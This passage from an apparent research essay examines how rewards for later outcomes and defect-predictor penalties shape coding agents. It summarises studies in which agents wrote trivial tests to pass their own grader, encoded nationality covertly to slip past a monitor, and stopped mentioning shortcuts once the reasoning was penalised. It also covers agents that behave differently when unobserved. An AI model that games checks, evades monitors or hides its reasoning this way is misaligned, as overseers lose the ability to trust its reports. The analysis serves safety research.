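The penalty must be large enough to make shortcuts score lower than clean fixes. In the earlier worked example, shortcuts passed 90% of the time and clean fixes 60%, and 80% of passing shortcuts later caused harm worth 0.5. This predictor would flag 60% of the passing shortcuts and 20% of the passing clean fixes. If only passing attempts can be penalized, and each flagged one loses b, shortcuts score 0.90 − 0.54b on average and clean fixes 0.60 − 0.12b. When b is 0.5, the size of the harm, shortcuts still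 score higher, by 0.63 to 0.54. They score lower only when b exceeds about 0.71.

A developer who knows the predictor's error rates can correct for them. Subtracting 0.8 from each flagged pass and adding 0.2 to each unflagged one gives averages of 0.54 for shortcuts and 0.60 for clean fixes, exactly their true values.

### What happens after the policy adapts

These error rates were measured on changes the policy made before it was trained on the predictor. Suppose 35 of the 50 defective changes have a kind of defect that the predictor always detects, and the other 15 have a kind it never detects. With b = 0.5, the average penalty is 0.5 for a detected defect, 0.1 for a clean change and zero for an undetected defect. Because of the false alarms, code with an undetected defect scores higher on average than clean code.

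The next table uses the earlier rule that a round of training adds ten times the difference in score to the log-odds. It assumes that all these changes pass the tests equally often.

| Rounds of training | Changes with a defect | Defects that the predictor flags | All changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 70% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| 2 | 10.4% | about 0% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 24.1% | about 0% | 15.2% |

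The first round removes nearly all the recognised defects, and the total falls slightly. After that, the unrecognised defects spread. The number of warnings falls throughout, so a developer who tracked only warnings would think the code was still improving.

The result would be better if the policy could learn which clean changes trigger false alarms and avoid those too. Clean code would then escape the penalty, and defects would settle at about 2% of changes. But the unrecognised defects would still spread if they come from shortcuts that pass the tests more often.

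The predictor could be retrained on the policy's new mistakes, much as the Qwen team kept updating its monitor in *The Verification Horizon*, but the new labels would be available only after somebody had found and repaired the defects.

### How good are current predictors?

The predictor in the example is slightly better than a recent research system from *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026), which was tested on 11 Apache projects using only information available at the time of each change. The geometric mean of the share of defects caught and the share of clean changes left unflagged was 0.71 for that system and would be 0.75 for the predictor in the example. The system ranked a random defective change above a random clean one 81% of the time, compared with 75% for a much simpler model that used only the number of added lines.

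These figures probably overstate how much a predictor would help in training, because they come from comparing changes to different files at different times. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which mostly edit the same files. If a file's history adds 0.3 to the predictor's output for every attempt, GRPO removes that 0.3 when it subtracts the group's mean.

A file's history may account for much of the predictors' success. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried to predict whether anybody would later modify a file that an agent had changed. A model that used the file's size and recent changes ranked a random pair of files correctly 78% of the time, compared with 70% for models that read the code. Most modifications are not bug fixes, so this is only indirect evidence about defects. A code-reading model did little better than chance at predicting which added lines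 would change.

A useful training signal therefore has to come mostly from the code itself. In *ReDef*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models trained to predict defects understand code changes. They collected 3,164 defective and 10,268 clean changes from 22 C and C++ projects, identifying the defective ones mainly by explicit reverts. When they distorted the changes, for instance by swapping the added and deleted lines, accuracy barely fell, which suggests that the models relied on superficial clues. A predictor like this could penalise an agent as much for removing a broad exception handler as for adding one. The models were older and much weaker than today's best, which may do better.

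The labels are another weakness. Nam and colleagues cite a study in which only about half of the changes SZZ flagged had caused the bug. Simpler rules can be worse. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 22.9% of agents' pull requests had a later fix to the same file within 30 days, five times the share with a verified repair. For security flaws, *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) warns that the choice of labelling rule can substantially change the training data and a predictor's measured performance. A project's acceptance of a change can't replace these labels. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that whether a project merges an agent's performance fix depends most on how it has treated agents' earlier pull requests.

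### From human changes to agents' changes

Most of the repository history available for training a predictor consists of changes made by people. No published study seems to have tested directly whether such a predictor works on agents' changes, which differ from people's in several ways that could make its predictions less accurate.

Agents write longer commit messages than people do. The median is 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people, according to *Agent or Human?* (2026). Many defect predictors use these messages as input, and an agent in training could learn to lower its predicted risk by rewording them. Leaving the messages out of the input would be safer.

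The size of a change may also be misleading. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI are smaller and more localised than human ones but need more follow-up changes. A predictor that has learned from human commits that small changes are safe would underestimate the risk of commits involving AI.

Human and AI code also have different kinds of faults. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), more than half of the problems a static analyser flagged in human-written Python concerned interfaces. Code from two AI models had many structural problems that were rare in human code, such as reused global names. These warnings aren't confirmed bugs, but a predictor trained on human code can't learn much about faults that rarely appear in it.

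Studies disagree on whether agents' changes are riskier overall. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a verified repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones in the same projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to their origins and found agents slightly less likely to have caused them. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. This disagreement matters less for training, because a predictor only has to rank attempts at the same task correctly. If it underestimates the risk of every agent change by the same amount, the error cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean.

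Researchers could test that ability with Foresight-SWE by collecting many attempts at each task, keeping those that pass the original tests, and checking whether a predictor trained on human changes assigns higher risk to the attempts that fail the later tests. If it doesn't, a developer could train one on agents' changes. At a repair rate of 4.5%, the developer would need about 70,000 merged pull requests to find as many defective examples as ReDef has. All of them would have to be old enough for their defects to have surfaced, and by then the models that wrote them may have been replaced by newer ones that write code differently.

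## Does rewarding agents for later outcomes create new risks?

An agent rewarded only at the end of a task gains nothing from what happens after the grader scores its change. Using follow-on tasks and feedback from real use to reward later outcomes can encourage careful work, but it can also encourage the agent to influence how those outcomes are measured. If the agent is rewarded when fewer problems are reported, it can earn that reward by making problems harder to notice as well as by causing fewer of them.

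An agent can learn to reduce the number of recorded problems without planning to. Over many attempts, some changes will reduce that number by accident, and the policy update makes whatever preceded a high score more likely. Cursor's model learned to make broken tool calls and ask needless questions, which shows how quickly training can reinforce such accidents.

### Influencing the later measurement

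Agents often add tests along with a fix. If the grader for later tasks runs the project's tests, including any the agent wrote, weak tests make those tasks easier to pass. In the payments program, the agent might even write a test that requires every unreadable amount to count as zero. A later agent that replaced the broad exception handler would fail this test, so the handler would probably stay.

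If copies of the policy do the later tasks, the reward doesn't penalize code that only those copies can follow. The agent could describe each bank's file format in a table of one-letter codes that another copy can read easily but a programmer cannot.

Incident reports depend on somebody noticing a fault. Suppose the developer deducts the harm from every incident that people report within a fixed window. Once commas arrive, people always report the clean fix's stopped import, which is cheap to repair, but they discover the handler's corrupted ledger within the window in only a tenth of cases. With invented figures for the harm, the scores are:

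| | Clean fix | Broad handler |
|---|---|---|
| Harm once commas arrive | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of cases reported in time | 100% | 10% |
| Average deduction | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average reward | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| True value | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The tests alone scored the two fixes equally. The delayed reward favours the handler because silent failures generate fewer reports than visible ones. For the delayed reward to favour the other fix, people would have to discover more than 20% of the corrupted ledgers in time.

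An agent can also reduce complaints through what it tells people about its work. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examined models that were rewarded for changing a listener's beliefs. Of the 42 persuasion strategies it considered, misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among those most strongly associated with success, although several honest strategies also worked. The listener was another language model and persuasion was the whole task, so the study is only a loose guide to what a coding agent would write when summarizing a change.

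### Penalties that depend on being caught

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn a reward for completing a task and lose some of it when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays when

gain from breaking it > chance of detection × penalty

A developer can raise the penalty, but more training can make the agent better at avoiding detection. Each time the chance of detection halves, the penalty has to double to have the same effect. Baum therefore argues that further training can make an agent less safe.

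*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) extends the argument to agents that behave differently when nobody would notice. Such an agent scores as well as an honest one where the monitor works and better where it doesn't, so the reward never favours the honest agent. An honest policy is simpler, so training may still produce it, but pretrained models can already often tell when they are being tested, which makes the conditional policy easier to learn.

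These arguments are theoretical, but *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) has experimental evidence for part of them. In one task, where the reward depended on reports about a repair, training raised the reported score nearly to its maximum while actual progress on the repair declined. In another task, where the reward depended on verified work, the agent did more real work but did some of it with resources it had no permission to use.

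### How MONA removes the incentive

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that avoids rewarding an agent for setting up later steps. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary training chooses the action at step t to raise the discounted sum of all rewards from then on. MONA keeps only the immediate reward, r_t, and adds an approval score:

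r_t + approval_t

An overseer, which may be a person or a model, sets the approval by judging how useful the action will be for later steps, without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

Farquhar and colleagues state the effect as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and that thing can affect a reward that counts towards the action. In ordinary training, every later state and reward meets this condition, but under MONA only the state and rewards of the current step do. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing by using that action to set up a high score later.

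### Writing the tests for one's own code

One of their experiments resembles the weak tests in the payments program. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash works on a short Python problem in two steps. It first writes ten tests, which a language model scores for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. It then writes the code, and its score for this step is the share of its own tests that the code passes. The test-writing score counts a tenth as much as the code score.

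Suppose one set of tests covers the problem well and the code passes 80% of them, while another set is trivial and the code passes them all. Both sets are correct. Leaving out some small penalties and any discounting, the first step is reinforced as follows:

| Tests | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they raise the score of the next step, writing the code. MONA does not count the code score towards the tests, so trivial tests have no advantage over non-trivial ones. This is the only difference between the two methods, which use the same scores.

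The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents' code had improved, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent used Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent later settled on code that returned a constant. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on independent tests that neither agent had seen.

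The result shows that ordinary training can teach an agent to weaken its own grader within a few hundred steps. How often this would happen elsewhere is unclear, because the researchers designed the task to make such cheating possible. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve during training.

In a second experiment, an agent summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The agent scored 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality. The ordinary agent scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality covertly,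 by describing the same finances more gloomily for English applicants, for whom the right answer was always rejection. The MONA agent scored about 0.4.

### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It made a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant, and MONA would probably not have taught it that move. In theory, training with MONA produces the best possible policy if the overseer is perfect. Because MONA is likely to miss some good strategies, the researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for them. They intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

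Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a learned overseer. Camera Dropbox is a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original work's reference results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to recognise intended and cheating behaviour. The best run still had no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

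The 88-point shortfall may have little to do with MONA. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. So the experiment doesn't settle whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

### Foresight or outcomes

For a coding agent, the natural step may be a whole episode. In that case, ordinary training is already short-sighted about later tasks but lacks the approval. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Most remedies for late defects fit somewhere in that ranking.

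| Basis for the approval | Closest counterpart for coding agents |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how it would finish the work itself | A maintainer approves only changes they could build on |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be | A judge model estimates later trouble from the code |
| A more powerful predictor does this for the overseer | A research team or a strong defect predictor |
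| The overseer finishes the work in a simulation | People or a separate model do the follow-on tasks |
| The agent finishes the work in a simulation | The policy does the follow-on tasks itself |
| The real outcome determines the approval | Delayed feedback from real use |

Further down the table, the reward uses more information about what actually happens, and the agent has more to gain from influencing it. The safest options require foresight, which Horthy doubts judge models have. If the overseer doesn't think of commas, it will approve the broad handler, and MONA will reinforce it. Because the handler doesn't depend on later steps, it is a *single-step* reward hack, which MONA doesn't prevent.

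The two approaches therefore address different failures. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, hindsight corrected a single-step hack, the chatbot's false claims about products. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight brings back the incentive for hacks that take several steps, and they would rather handle single-step hacks by giving the overseer better tools. For today's coding agents, hindsight seems the more useful of the two, since swallowed exceptions and missed cases are single-step failures that already do damage. The other approach will become relatively more useful if developers reward long chains of work in which the agent also writes the tests.

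### Successors and measurements out of reach

A separate successor supplies real outcomes and never trains alongside the agent. Farquhar and colleagues tested this approach in the loan task by basing the approval of each summary on the decision that a frozen model made after reading it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the frozen model responded to the tone without being trained to do so.

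But that trick worked only because the final score rewarded decisions based on nationality. If the hidden tests of a follow-on task check the right behaviour, and the first agent can't change them, then helping the successor pass is mostly what the developer wants. Removing the first agent's comments before the successor starts would remove one way to influence it, but would also stop rewarding useful documentation.

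How later outcomes are measured matters more than the successor. In the payments example, the bank also sends a statement with the day's total. A separate program could compare the ledger with that total every night and expose the missing payments after the first bad import, even if the import program reported no error. An agent would then gain nothing by writing a handler that fails silently. Few kinds of software have such an independent record, though, and none exists for code debt.

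A developer can also use later outcomes as information without rewarding the agent for the outcomes of its own changes. For example, the developer can train a defect predictor only on changes by people and earlier models, so the current agent gains nothing by hiding its errors from users. However, if the training records consist of bug reports, the predictor will learn to classify changes that fail silently as safe. To avoid this, the developer would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of changes, including those that nobody complained about.

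Another compromise is to limit how many later tasks count toward the reward. The first change could earn credit for one follow-on task but not for a chain of four. In the grid world, agents that planned further ahead generally performed better but also cheated more often.

### A penalty on visible signs

One Google training run suggests what can happen when a penalty depends on signs that a model can hide. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

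During the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model's use of such words stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

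If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46, even though a developer who looked only at the wording would have seen a large improvement.

Penalties on late defects could fail in the same way if they target evidence that the agent can remove without fixing anything, such as a comment that the code handles only empty amounts, a warning in a log, or an analyser warning. Deleting the comment would raise the agent's score but hide the limitation from the next programmer. A penalty is safer when it targets the fault itself. If a test imports an amount with a comma and checks the ledger, the agent's code has to handle the comma to pass. Similarly, the Qwen team's monitor nearly eliminated visits to forbidden web pages because it targeted the visits themselves. A rule against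 broad exception handlers falls between these cases, since an agent could satisfy it by listing twenty specific exceptions and suppressing them all.

The Google run is limited evidence for this, because it involved reasoning and not code. In the loan task, the agent hid nationality even in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded mentions of it, so models sometimes conceal things even when disclosure isn't penalised. Still, a simple calculation shows how penalties could affect what an agent tells its users. Suppose a hidden defect reduces the reward by 0.5 if people find it, and they find 15% of such defects within three weeks. An agent that keeps quiet about a defect then loses 0.075 on average. If the grader deducts more than that when the agent admits a weakness in its closing message, training will teach the agent to leave the admission out.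 Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and the same rule would make sense for admissions in comments and summaries. Rewarding admissions would go too far, because an agent could earn the reward by attaching the same warning to every change.
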